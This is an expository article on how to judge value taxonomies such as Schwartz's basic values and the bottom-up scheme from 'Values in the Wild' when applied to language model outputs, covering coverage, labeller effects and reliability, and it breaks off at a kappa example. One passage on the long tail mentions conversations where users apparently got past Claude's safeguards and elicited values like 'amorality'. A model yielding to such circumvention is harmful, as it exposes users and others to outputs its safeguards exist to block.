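# Criteria for judging value taxonomies applied to AI behavior

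## What a value taxonomy is and what is being judged

A value taxonomy is a set of categories, often in levels, that researchers use to sort and compare the values that people or texts express. Psychologists built the best-known taxonomies to describe people. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now answer many questions that have no single correct answer, and researchers want to know which values shape those answers. Some researchers apply the psychologists' categories to model responses, while others derive new categories from the responses. The resulting schemes range from four axes to more than three thousand labels. Choosing among them requires standards for comparing them. It also requires care about what a published score measures, because the categories are only one of several things that affect the score.

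### One answer, two descriptions

A user complains that her job has drifted away from the role she accepted. The model suggests that she draw up a new set of duties and propose it to her manager, and that she treat the unfamiliar work as a chance to build skills. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude, discusses a case much like this one. It interprets the first suggestion as expressing "personal agency" and the second as expressing "professional growth". The labelling model was told to describe each value in one to four words, as accurately and precisely as possible, and did not choose these labels from a list.

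A second description of the same answer uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten values. The first suggestion fits self-direction, which Schwartz defines in *Basic Human Values* as independent thought and action. The second suggestion fits achievement if the purpose of the new skills is to succeed by other people's standards, and self-direction if it is to develop one's own abilities. The answer doesn't make clear which purpose is meant, so two careful labellers could disagree without either making a mistake.

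Both descriptions are defensible, but they have different uses. "Personal agency" and "professional growth" preserve the workplace context, which would help someone who wants to know how Claude handles career questions. "Self-direction" omits that context but makes comparison possible, since the same word can describe a political speech, a survey respondent or another model's reply about retirement. Using it also implies a claim about how values relate, because Schwartz's theory places self-direction opposite security, conformity and tradition, while "personal agency" has no fixed opposite.

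The study of model behavior needs to define a value as a normative consideration (one about what is good or what ought to happen) that appears to guide a response. Huang and colleagues chose this definition for practical reasons, and they judge values from the text without making claims about the model's inner states. Schwartz defines values more strictly, as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He also counts them as beliefs tied to emotion. A single reply that recommends learning new skills expresses a value under the first definition, but under Schwartz's it is at most evidence of one, because nothing yet shows that the same priority would appear in a conversation about marriage or taxes. Researchers who sort single replies into Schwartz's categories use his terms but only part of his concept. That may do no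 harm, but it weakens any inference from "this reply expresses self-direction" to "this model values self-direction".

The labeller is the person, classifier or language model that assigns categories to a text by recognising the values it expresses. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), which tests language models as labellers over Schwartz's ten values, requires the model to name the value a text expresses, regardless of the model's own preferences or whether the situation is morally acceptable. A text can also mention a value while rejecting it. For example, a reply that warns against chasing promotion is about achievement but argues against it. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), a study of 35 language model configurations, therefore does not average results from labellers that register only a value's presence with results from those that also register support or opposition.

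The labels on many responses together give a value profile, which is the strength or frequency of every category for one model in one setting. In Schwartz's basic scheme, a profile is ten numbers. The elicitation format is how the researcher obtains the behavior. The career reply above is a free answer. The researcher could instead have asked the model to rate a finished reply, or to choose between a reply urging the user to reshape her job and one urging her to keep it safe.

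### Schwartz's theory of basic values

Schwartz's scheme is theory-driven, meaning that a theory fixes the categories before anyone examines model outputs. He derives each of his ten values from at least one of three requirements of human existence: the needs of individuals as biological organisms, the coordination of social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for example, comes from the requirements of interaction and group survival, since people who live together have to restrain impulses that would hurt others. Self-direction comes from an organism's need for mastery and from the autonomy that interaction requires. A language model is not an organism with a group to keep alive, so the derivation doesn't show that the ten categories fit its behavior. They may still fit, because models learn from human writing and answer human questions.

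The table gives the ten values in the order of the circle described below, with the narrower values into which Schwartz later divided them.

| Value | Motivational goal | Broader group | Values in the 19-value version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change | Self-direction in thought; self-direction in action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change | Stimulation |
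| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement | Achievement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | Dominance; resources; face (public image, on the border with security) |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation | Personal security; societal security |
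| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break norms | Conservation | Conformity to rules; interpersonal conformity |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation | Tradition; humility (on the border with self-transcendence) |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence | Concern for equality and justice; nature; tolerance |

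Most AI research uses the theory's list of ten values, but the more distinctive part of the theory is the circle in which Schwartz arranges them. Values with similar motives are close together, and values with conflicting motives are far apart. Pursuing personal success often strengthens a person's social position, so achievement is next to power. It also tends to get in the way of helping others, so achievement is far from benevolence. Seeking novelty undermines old customs, so stimulation conflicts with tradition. Tradition and conformity are close because both involve submitting to outside expectations. Two dimensions summarize the pattern: self-enhancement versus self-transcendence, and openness to change versus conservation. Hedonism shares elements of openness and self-enhancement.

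The circle allows predictions that a plain list does not. If voting for a left-wing party correlates most positively with universalism and most negatively with security, then the correlations for the other eight values should fall with each step around the circle from universalism to security, in either direction. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations. He has less evidence that the list is complete, and he concedes that no definitive test exists. His best evidence comes from 18 countries, where researchers added survey items for local values they thought the list had missed. These items correlated as expected with the existing ten values and gave no evidence of an eleventh value.

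In 1992 Schwartz called his division of the circle into categories arbitrary, and later work compares the values to colors on a color wheel, which shade into one another. Building on that point, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided the same circle into 19 narrower values and tested them with a new questionnaire on 6,059 people in ten countries. Statistical analysis distinguished the 19 values and largely supported their predicted order.

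One reason for the finer division was that a broad category can hide which of its parts predicts a belief. An earlier study in Italy, Spain and Germany split security into concern for the stability of society and concern for one's own safety. The first strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, but the second did not. The career example also depends on how the values are defined. The 2012 revision removed competence from the definition of achievement and defined self-direction in thought as the freedom to cultivate one's own ideas and abilities. "Professional growth", which could count as achievement under the ten-value definitions, is now closer to self-direction.

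Schwartz and colleagues let researchers use all 19 values or merge neighboring ones into the original ten, the four broader groups, or a simple split between growth and self-protection, depending on their question. "Schwartz's values" is therefore a family of taxonomies at several levels of detail, and a result obtained with one version may not hold for another.

Studies of language models often leave the circle out of their analysis. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), which detects the 19 values in political texts, prints the circle to orient the reader but treats each value as an independent yes-or-no question. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), an exception, compares directions in a language model's internal activity that correspond to the ten values and finds that two dimensions account for 72.5% of the variation among them. The map of these directions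 resembles the theoretical circle fairly well for the four broader groups (an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7), and the match for the ten separate values is better than chance. This suggests that the model has learned how people relate these values to one another, but it doesn't show whether the model's advice to users follows the same pattern of trade-offs.

### Schemes built from model outputs

Bottom-up taxonomies are built by extracting values from model outputs and grouping them. Huang and colleagues had a language model name the values in Claude's conversations without a preset list, then grouped the 3,307 resulting labels into a hierarchy. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) compresses those labels into four axes, including one from warmth to rigor. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues,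 2025) extracts values from text written by many models and statistically reduces them to five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

### Where the standards come from

Other fields have long had to judge classifications, and the list of criteria that transfers most easily comes from information systems, the study of computing in organizations. In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and could not identify how 30 of them had arrived at their categories. In response, they proposed a procedure for building taxonomies and five properties that a useful taxonomy must have.

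Nickerson and colleagues say a taxonomy must be concise, with few enough categories for a researcher to remember and apply. It must also be robust, with enough categories to differentiate the objects of interest, and comprehensive, with a place for every known object in the domain. An extendible taxonomy can add categories when new kinds of object appear, and an explanatory one helps the user understand the nature of an object without listing its every detail. Nickerson and colleagues note that conciseness and robustness can conflict, and they attach no numbers to any of the five properties.

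Three of the five have direct counterparts for value taxonomies. Conciseness corresponds to parsimony, and comprehensiveness to coverage, the share of observed value expressions that fit a category without being forced. Robustness corresponds to discriminability, the degree to which profiles differ between models or contexts by more than noise. This differs from the ordinary sense of "robust", which describes a result that holds when the method changes. Extendibility matters less for a single comparison than over the years, as models take on new tasks.

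The formal definition behind the list fits values less comfortably. Nickerson and colleagues define a taxonomy as a set of n dimensions, each with at least two characteristics that are mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive:

T = {Dᵢ, i = 1, …, n | Dᵢ = {Cᵢⱼ, j = 1, …, kᵢ; kᵢ ≥ 2}}

Every object thus has exactly one characteristic on every dimension. If Schwartz's ten values form a single dimension, each text must express exactly one of them, which the career reply does not. The usual fix is to make each value its own dimension with two characteristics, present and absent. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* does this with 19 yes-or-no questions. But a response marked "absent" on all 19 still satisfies the definition, even if it expresses a value that none of them covers, so coverage has to be tested separately.

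Nickerson and colleagues treat their five properties as necessary but not sufficient for a useful taxonomy. They aim for usefulness because they think nobody can define the best taxonomy. A taxonomy's usefulness depends on its purpose, which the builder should decide first. Classifying computers for buyers interested in processing power, for example, requires different categories from classifying them by how people use them. The only sufficient condition Nickerson and colleagues offer is that others use the taxonomy, and they admit that this is circular. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021) revisited the method eight years later in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* and found that researchers applied it inconsistently and still needed guidance on evaluation.

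The list also has a gap that matters a good deal for values. It assumes that once the categories exist, people can see which object belongs where. That assumption is reasonable for mobile applications, the paper's test case, but doubtful for a value like "professional growth". When placing an object takes judgment, the placement becomes a measurement, and measurement theory supplies two further ideas.

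Reliability is the degree to which different labellers assign the same categories to the same text. Validity is the degree to which a label correctly describes what it is applied to. Labels that vary between labellers can hardly be valid, but labellers can also agree on a wrong label. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used five language models to assign Schwartz's values to the items of an international values survey, with the votes of several models meant to cancel out the errors of any one. For the question of how important friends are in the respondent's life, all five chose stimulation and conformity. That label is probably wrong, because Schwartz defines benevolence as concern for the welfare of people with whom one is in frequent personal contact, which makes it the obvious candidate. Language models learn from overlapping bodies of text, so they may share mistakes that adding more models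 would not correct.

Human questionnaires have the same problem. Schwartz's original survey classifies an item about being healthy as personal security. But Schwartz and colleagues note that in 45% of 255 samples, answers to that item fell in a part of the circle distant from security, which suggests that health means different things in different cultures. In questionnaire research, "reliability" often means how well the items for one value correlate with each other, rather than how well labellers agree. Broad values scored poorly on this measure because the items that covered all their facets were so diverse, which was another reason for the 19-value version.

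Ye and colleagues test value taxonomies for two of the several forms of validity. Structural validity is the extent to which specific values group together as the taxonomy specifies. In the standard test, confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher models the data as X = FΛᵀ + ε, where X contains the measurements of specific values, F the scores on the broad categories, Λ the strength of each specific value's link to each category, and ε whatever remains unexplained. The better this model fits data not used to build the taxonomy, the stronger the case for the taxonomy's structure. Predictive validity is the extent to which scores in the taxonomy predict something outside it, such as how safely an AI model behaves.

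### The attribution problem

Suppose a study applies Schwartz's ten values to model responses and finds that a third of the responses fit no category. That figure depends on the scheme, the labeller, the sample of responses and the elicitation format. Any of these could have produced it, so it doesn't by itself show that the scheme is too narrow.

*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) shows how much the labeller and the sample of texts can change a taxonomy's measured coverage. The study collected morals that people and language models drew from the same stories, and had two language models label each moral with Schwartz's ten values or with "none". GPT-4o labelled 35.9% of the human morals "none", while Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 4.8% that way. The texts and categories were identical, so the difference comes from the labeller. The sample matters as much. GPT-4o found no Schwartz value in only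 2.6% of the morals written by models, and Gemini in only 0.1%. The share of morals that received a value therefore ranges from 64.1% to 99.9%. Even the lowest figure is ambiguous, because "none" may mean that a moral expresses a value outside the ten or that it expresses no value at all.

The labeller also includes its instructions, which can determine a result in advance. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), people selected value labels for answers to particular situations, and a language model then mapped each label to exactly one of Schwartz's ten values, choosing the closest if several were related. This is a sensible way to build profiles, but because the instructions did not allow "none" as an answer, coverage would be 100% under any scheme. Instructions also differ in whether they define the values. The mapping model in that study received definitions and sample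 items for each value, while the labellers in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* saw only the ten names.

Chetvergov and colleagues varied the labeller more systematically, running five automatic labelling procedures, all based on Schwartz's values, over the same free answers. One procedure found some value in 53.1% of the answers, and the other four found one in 96% or more. A procedure that classifies sentence by sentence found more than one value in 1.1% of answers, while another found more than one in 95.7%. The choice of procedure can therefore determine whether model answers appear to usually express a single value or several.

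The same study holds the situations constant and varies how the models respond. Each model rated prepared responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs, and wrote its own answer. For one model, GLM-4.7, the top values were stimulation and benevolence in its ratings, self-direction and benevolence in its choices, and security and achievement in its free answers. Across 17 configurations, the order of the ten values in the ratings had a median correlation of 0.73 with the order in the choices, but only 0.43 with the order in the free answers. These correlations are exploratory because the main labelling procedure left too many texts without a value to meet the study's requirements, and some of the drop may come from the labelling. The drop is still a reason not to treat a questionnaire result as a fact about how a model talks to users. Schwartz himself keeps the theory separate from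 the instruments that measure it. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments* presents four questionnaires for one set of basic values.

Finally, the sample depends on decisions that readers easily overlook. Huang and colleagues kept only the 308,210 of 700,000 conversations that called for subjective judgment. A scheme tested on the discarded conversations, many of them factual, would have had far fewer values to classify.

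Let F(S, L, R, E) be the figure that a study reports for scheme S, labeller L, responses R and elicitation format E. Comparing two papers' results usually means comparing F(S₁, L₁, R₁, E₁) with F(S₂, L₂, R₂, E₂), and the difference could come from any of the four variables. Comparing F(S₁, L, R, E) with F(S₂, L, R, E) isolates the effect of the scheme. In this comparison, the same labeller labels the same responses, obtained in the same way, once with each set of categories. The instructions should differ only in the categories and their definitions, and both versions should allow "none".

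If this comparison is run with only one labeller, a scheme may come out ahead because the labeller is better trained on it. A classifier trained on Schwartz's values will apply them better than categories missing from its training, and a language model's training data presumably includes far more about Schwartz than about a taxonomy from last year. Repeating the comparison with several labellers would show whether the same scheme comes out ahead each time. If the order changes with the labeller, the result applies only to each pairing of scheme and labeller, not to the scheme in general.

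Of the studies discussed here, Ye and colleagues come closest to this design. They took prompts and safety scores from an existing safety benchmark, collected responses from a set of models, and measured the values in those responses with a single automatic tool. They then expressed the measurements in different value systems, including Schwartz's and their own five factors, and trained a simple classifier on each version to predict which of two models was safer. The responses and the measuring tool stay fixed while the categories change, so a difference in accuracy is evidence about the categories. The test is not quite neutral, though, because they had extracted the five factors from measurements made with the same tool. The factors may therefore reflect the tool's biases as well as the models' behavior. Repeating the test with a second tool that was not used to build either scheme would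 show how much of the difference remains.

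## Coverage: whether the categories fit what models do

A value with no category in a scheme can't appear in a profile, however careful the labeller is, so gaps in coverage distort later comparisons. A conversation from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, shows how a scheme can fall short. A user asked the chatbot to prove that Islam forbids currency trading. The chatbot declined to rule on a religious matter, explained why some scholars forbid the practice and others allow it, and recommended asking a qualified scholar. Huang and colleagues use the conversation to illustrate their extraction method, and their labelling model found four values in the chatbot's replies: epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise.

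Suppose a labeller has to sort religious respect, neutrality and epistemic humility into Schwartz's 19 values. Religious respect fits fairly easily under tradition or tolerance. Neutrality has no obvious place, so the scheme has a gap there. Epistemic humility is a forced fit under Schwartz's humility, which means accepting one's own insignificance in the larger scheme of things, whereas the chatbot was admitting the limits of what it could judge. A category such as hedonism may also stay empty because nothing the model writes belongs in it, but this failure shows up only across many conversations.

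If a sample contains n value expressions, of which u have no category and f sit in a poor one, then

coverage = (n − u − f) / n

A study can count u if its labeller may answer "none". Counting f requires someone to reread the labels, because a forced label looks like any other in the data. Empty categories don't enter the formula, so a scheme with ten perfect categories and ninety unused ones would score 100%.

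Some study formats hide gaps in coverage. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* asks the labeller for one primary Schwartz value and two alternatives for every text. This suits a test of recognition, but it sets u to zero. *Do LLMs Have Values?* collected about 31.8 million survey answers from 106 models and converted them into scores on the ten Schwartz values, which discarded anything the answers expressed outside those ten.

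An empty category is harder to interpret, because the test material may not have asked about that value. To check for this, *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) assigns each of its 140 statements to one of Schwartz's 19 values and leaves any value with fewer than eight statements out of some comparisons. At least one value had to fall short, since eight statements for each of the 19 would require 152. If the material gives a value a fair chance to appear and its category is still empty, that may be a finding about the model rather than a flaw in the scheme.

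### What there is to cover

A taxonomy's coverage depends on which conversations count. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) searched 10,000 opening requests from WildChat for conflicts between values, considering only people seeking advice. Its classifier found 92 such requests, about 0.9% of the sample, whereas Huang and colleagues kept 44% of their conversations. The two studies used different platforms and different definitions of which conversations count. A taxonomy that fits all 92 requests could still fail on most of the conversations Huang and colleagues kept.

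Huang and colleagues' filter sorts conversations into four levels of subjectivity. Asking for the capital of France is purely objective, and asking for help debugging a function is mostly objective. Asking how to design an application is mostly subjective, because the answer depends on the user's needs, and asking whether to become a vegetarian is purely subjective. They kept only the two subjective levels because they thought value judgments hardly ever show in the rest. That is plausible for factual questions like the one about France, but less obvious for debugging, where a fix can be careful or hasty.

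Coverage also depends on what counts as a value. In another WildChat conversation, a user asks for a shorter title for an artificial pudding cake sold online, and the chatbot supplies one. The main extraction prompt, which counts values the model shows as well as those it states, yields helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. A stricter prompt, which counts only stated values and excludes ordinary good service, yields none, so a scheme would have nothing to cover. In the full sample, the main prompt found no model values in only 1.4% of conversations. Huang and colleagues counted users' values only when stated, and found none in 54.9% of conversations.

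### How *Values in the Wild* built its taxonomy

The 700,000 conversations came from free and paying users of Claude.ai in one week of February 2025, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 91% of them. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, applied the subjectivity filter, which left 308,210 conversations.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation and named the values in the assistant's messages. The prompt listed four kinds of evidence: cases where the assistant endorses the user's values and helps achieve them, values it promotes through its own choices and framing, considerations it adds that the user had not raised, and cases where it redirects a request. The model named an average of four values per conversation. To protect users, the system discarded any label that occurred in only one or a few conversations, so the rarest values were lost before the grouping began. This left 3,307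 distinct values.

The grouping worked upward from these labels. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that similar meanings lie close together, placed each label in a space, and a standard clustering algorithm divided the space into neighborhoods. For each neighborhood a language model proposed broader categories, after looking at nearby labels outside the neighborhood as well. It merged duplicates among the proposals, assigned every label to the most suitable parent, and renamed each parent to match what it now contained. The procedure then repeated one level up. Huang and colleagues specified four levels with five categories at the top, and a formula set the planned size of each level:

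nₗ / nₗ₋₁ = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

With 3,307 labels at the base, five categories at the top and four levels in total, each level should have about 11.5% as many categories as the one below, which gives roughly 380 and 44 for the two middle levels. The finished taxonomy has 266 and 26, probably because the model merged duplicates. Huang and colleagues then reviewed every cluster by hand and rewrote unclear, wordy or inaccurate names and descriptions.

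| Top category | Share of value expressions | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Getting things done well: quality, efficiency, use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Gaining, organizing and checking knowledge |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community, respect between people |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security, ethical treatment, prevention of harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, self-expression, autonomy, psychological wellbeing |

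This procedure almost guarantees that the scheme has no gaps in its own data, because the labels came from the conversations and every label received a parent. Huang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the process may have simplified some values or matched them "with a category in which they don't belong". They had people check extracted values against conversations, but that check doesn't show whether "filial piety" ended up under the right parent. A fair test of coverage needs conversations that weren't used to build the scheme.

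### Whether Schwartz's values cover the same ground

Practical and epistemic values together make up 53.6% of expressions. Huang and colleagues report that few of the human frameworks they examined include epistemic or analytical values such as "logical coherence". One exception is Milton Rokeach's list of 36 values, which, as *VALCON* (2026) summarizes it, includes wisdom among the ends people desire and honesty among the ways they prefer to behave. In Schwartz's framework, self-direction in thought is the closest to an epistemic value, but it concerns the freedom to form one's own ideas and has little to do with whether they are accurate or coherent.

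Huang and colleagues also write that every value in Schwartz's and Rokeach's lists seems to have an equivalent in their bottom-up taxonomy. Schwartz's "stimulation", for example, corresponds to "intellectual curiosity and exploration" and to "playfulness and humor". If the claim is right, their taxonomy covers Schwartz's values, but it may also contain values that Schwartz's list leaves out.

The claim is that every Schwartz value has a matching category, but Schwartz's scheme covers model behavior only if every category has a matching Schwartz value. The five most common values in Claude's responses give mixed results. Helpfulness could count as benevolence, although Schwartz restricts benevolence to people one is close to and a chatbot's users are strangers. Professionalism and thoroughness might once have counted as achievement, but the 2012 revision removed competence from that definition.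 Transparency is loosely related to dependability. Clarity has no counterpart that a labeller would pick unprompted. A proper test would have several labellers match all 266 first-level categories to Schwartz's definitions, with "none" as an option, and weight the results by how often each category occurs.

Labellers need a "none" option because they can always find a nearest category, even for a value that fits none of them well. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) maps twelve Chinese social values to their closest counterparts in Schwartz's circle and finds that a single Chinese value often spans a whole region of it. Such a mapping shows roughly where a value belongs, but not whether a labeller using Schwartz's categories could recover the distinctions among the original values.

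Autonomy is also hard to classify. Schwartz's self-direction category describes a person's own goal of thinking and acting independently. The bottom-up taxonomy separates personal, team, patient and learner autonomy, and all four fit this category if the label describes what a reply recommends. They fit poorly if it describes the speaker's own goal, because a model that defends a patient's right to refuse treatment, for example, is promoting someone else's independence. Anyone who applies human categories to an adviser has to choose between these readings, and few of the studies discussed here specify which one was used.

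Schwartz defines values as goals that hold across situations. Huang and colleagues measured how much each value's frequency varied between tasks, relative to its average, and found that transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness varied least. These values therefore come closest to meeting Schwartz's own requirement, which makes it harder to argue that a scheme of values can leave out standards of workmanship such as clarity and thoroughness because they are only means. Huang and colleagues conclude that AI systems may need frameworks of their own.

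Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, reach a similar conclusion. They trained language models to express particular values and rejected Schwartz's framework because it presumes an agent with coherent preferences and is hard to interpret or to express in conversation. Their example is a survey item about enjoying life's pleasures and being spoiled with luxury. This is a persuasive criticism of the questionnaire but a weaker one of the categories, because a reply can recommend pleasure without the model wanting any.

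### Baseline service and requested content

Annotators in *Values in the Wild* struggled to tell normal service from service that went beyond it, because developers train assistants to be helpful, professional and enthusiastic. This difficulty affects how much a scheme has to cover. Huang and colleagues considered removing the baseline of ordinary helpfulness to bring out more unusual values, but they kept it because service values make up a large part of what the assistant expresses.

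Arora and colleagues had the same difficulty with different material. They used the extraction prompt from *Values in the Wild* with a Mistral model to label four public datasets of paired responses, then asked people to check the labels. People confirmed the target value in 99% of the responses labelled with violence and 97% of those labelled with deception, but in only 38% of those labelled with empathy. They attribute the low figure to readers overlooking empathy because they expect it from every chatbot by default.

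Keeping the baseline follows from defining a value as a consideration that appears to guide a response, since helpfulness plainly guides most responses. But if a labeller assigns helpfulness to every competent answer, the label records competence rather than a choice. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may also be disposed to find helpfulness because its own training stressed it.

The other case is content written on request. If a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, the text expresses religious devotion, but whether that label applies to Claude is a separate question. Huang and colleagues note that willingness to write the prayer implies some acceptance, because Claude refuses requests it strongly disagrees with, but that accommodating a request is not the same as endorsing a view. They found this distinction hardest to draw for real-world material such as marketing copy,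 and easier for fiction, where a villain's speech about power is little evidence of the author's own values.

These decisions push measured coverage in opposite directions for Schwartz's scheme. The scheme fits baseline values such as clarity and thoroughness worst, so including them lowers its coverage. Requested content such as prayers, patriotic speeches and ambitious characters expresses tradition, security and power, which the scheme fits well, so including it raises coverage. A coverage figure for Schwartz's values therefore means little unless the study states both decisions. The stricter prompt in *Values in the Wild* excludes both baseline values and requested content. With that prompt, the common values are ethical and epistemic, led by "intellectual honesty" in 2.6% of conversations, so a scheme without epistemic categories would still have gaps.

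### The long tail

The frequencies in the taxonomy are very uneven. Five values account for nearly 24% of all value expressions, while 75% of the 3,307 values each occur less than 0.04% of the time. If the 0.04% is a share of conversations, as are the percentages in the list of the most common values, the threshold is about 123 of the 308,210 conversations.

A scheme's coverage can thus look very different depending on whether the study counts expressions or distinct values. The rare three quarters of values number about 2,480, and each appears in less than 0.04% of conversations. Together they account for less than one of the four expressions in an average conversation, so a scheme that missed all of them could still cover three quarters of what the model expresses.

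Whether this matters depends on what the tail contains. Much of it is specialized, such as "architectural clarity", and folding those values into a broader category would lose little of importance. But the tail also includes "sexual exploitation", "dominance" and "amorality", most of which appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or some 30 cases. Huang and colleagues suspected that users had circumvented the model's safeguards in those conversations, so they passed them to Anthropic's safety teams. For that kind of monitoring, a gap affecting one conversation in ten thousand may matter more than a gap affecting one in ten. Schwartz's scheme does better here than the overall shares suggest, because dominance is one of its 19 values, though it has no counterpart for amorality.

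### Other developers' models and agentic work

All the conversations behind the taxonomy came from one developer's chat service, and the labels are short English phrases even for conversations in other languages. Anthropic's follow-up of July 2026 widens the sample to newer Claude models and 20 languages. Anthropic merged the 3,307 labels by hand into 339 and had Claude mark each as present or absent in 309,815 conversations. Because the list is fixed, however, the results cannot include a value that first appears in Hindi conversations or in a newer model.

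Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, applied the taxonomy to models from three developers (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) as they debated who was at fault in 1,000 personal disputes from Reddit. The researchers started from the level just above the individual values, where they count 276 categories, and kept the 48 that were relevant to the disputes. More than four fifths of the categories were therefore not relevant here, although all of them had come from real conversations. The 48 were enough to describe differences between the three models' arguments. But the researchers chose them partly by how often they occurred in pilot runs, so the study can't show how much of what GPT-4.1 or Gemini expressed falls outside the taxonomy. They also caution that the taxonomy reflects one family of models in the role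 of assistant.

The evidence is thinner for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 4,335 tasks that draw on 332 value dimensions from 28 existing inventories. It doesn't test whether those dimensions cover what agents do, because each task starts from a pair of values in an inventory, and a scoring guide rates how far the agent's actions serve each of the two. An agent that acted on some third consideration would score low on both. In one inventory of everyday life values, family loyalty ranked first or second for 10 of the 14 models. That ranking reflects tasks written to make family loyalty an option, so it doesn't show how often the value arises when agents book travel or edit code.

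Dong and colleagues also compared four models' answers to multiple-choice items with their behavior in agentic tasks built from the same items, and found markedly different value profiles. The change of format may explain some of the difference. Even so, categories that fit a model's chat may not fit its work as an agent.

Bottom-up studies of agents exist, but they don't classify the agents' values. *AgentHabit* (2026) derives 23 axes from 408 records of agents at work, including when an agent asks for clarification and how it checks its results. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) builds its taxonomy from 565 descriptions of behavior in research papers. Checking one's results might express thoroughness or caution, and linking such habits to values would be a sensible next step. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) classifies the values of people who use the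 agent system OpenClaw. One of its analyses covers 73,093 online posts that fit 21 predefined values, but it leaves out posts for which the coding had produced a new value, and a test of coverage would have started with those.

Schwartz's categories can at least influence agentic work. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) instructed coding agents to follow one of his four broader groups of values. Openness to change improved performance on unseen data, and conservation reduced it below that of an agent with no assigned values. The agents' programs also differed in size and approach. But Liang and colleagues imposed these values, and an agent without such instructions might express others.

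### When the labeller finds a value everywhere

*Lessons Without Borders?*, a study of story morals, gives the clearest coverage figures for Schwartz's ten values. It used summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, in 14 languages. Three people wrote a moral for each story in each language, 588 in total, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote another 392 between them. The two models then labelled every moral, making a separate yes-or-no decision on each of the ten values. GPT-4o found no Schwartz value in 35.9% of the human morals and 2.6% of the model morals, while Gemini found none in 4.8% and 0.1%. Gemini's 0.1% can't be a simple share of the 392 model morals, since one moral would be 0.26%, but it is clearly close to zero.

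Under both labellers, Schwartz's scheme fits the morals written by models better than those written by people. In Claude's conversations, however, more than half of the value expressions belong to categories that the scheme fits poorly. Much of this difference comes from the kind of text sampled. Morals are lessons about how people should live, which is what Schwartz's theory describes, and they leave little room for values like clarity or technical excellence. Models also tend to write morals that state a widely shared value outright, such as GPT-4o's "the pursuit of truth and inner freedom requires courage". One person wrote that fate always finds you, which expresses no Schwartz value and perhaps no value at all.

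The gap between people and models may be somewhat exaggerated. To keep AI-written answers out of the human sample, the researchers replaced about 12% of the human morals because they resembled model output. This could have removed some of the human morals that fit Schwartz's values best. The researchers report that restoring the originals left the text-similarity results unchanged, but they report no such check for the value labels.

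Although their totals differed widely, the two labellers agreed on 85.3% of the yes-or-no decisions and ranked the ten values by frequency in much the same order (a correlation of 0.867). But each moral required ten decisions, so they disagreed on about 1.5 decisions per moral on average. Gemini marked values as present more often, and a few extra yeses are enough to move a moral out of the "none" group. *Lessons Without Borders?* suggests that the labellers may apply different thresholds and advises against treating the labels as ground truth.

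A simple equation shows how far a threshold can move the result. Let c be the true share of morals that fit a Schwartz value, s the share of those to which the labeller gives a value, and h the share of the remaining morals to which it gives one anyway. The measured share with a value is then

m = c·s + (1 − c)·h

GPT-4o assigned a value to 64.1% of the human morals (m), and Gemini to 95.2%. Both results are compatible with 60% of the morals actually fitting a value. If both models caught all of those, GPT-4o also assigned a value to about 10% of the morals that fit none, and Gemini to about 88%. The results are also compatible with a true share of 95%, in which case GPT-4o missed many values.

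Measuring h would help to decide between these readings. Researchers could mix in texts that people agree express no value in the scheme, such as weather reports or bare plot summaries, and count how often the labeller assigns one. If it labels nearly all of them, its near-perfect coverage on model responses reflects a low threshold for assigning values and is very weak evidence about the scheme.

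## Reliability: whether labellers agree on which values are present

When GPT-4o and Gemini labelled the story morals with Schwartz's values, they agreed on 85.3% of their yes-or-no decisions. Agreement can be this high partly because most short texts express only a few of the ten values, so two labellers will often both answer no. A useful measure of reliability has to correct for this.

### Raw agreement and kappa

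Raw agreement is the share of decisions on which two labellers give the same answer. Suppose two people read the same 100 replies from a model and decide whether each one expresses humility, which few replies do.

| | Second person: yes | Second person: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: yes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First person: no | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

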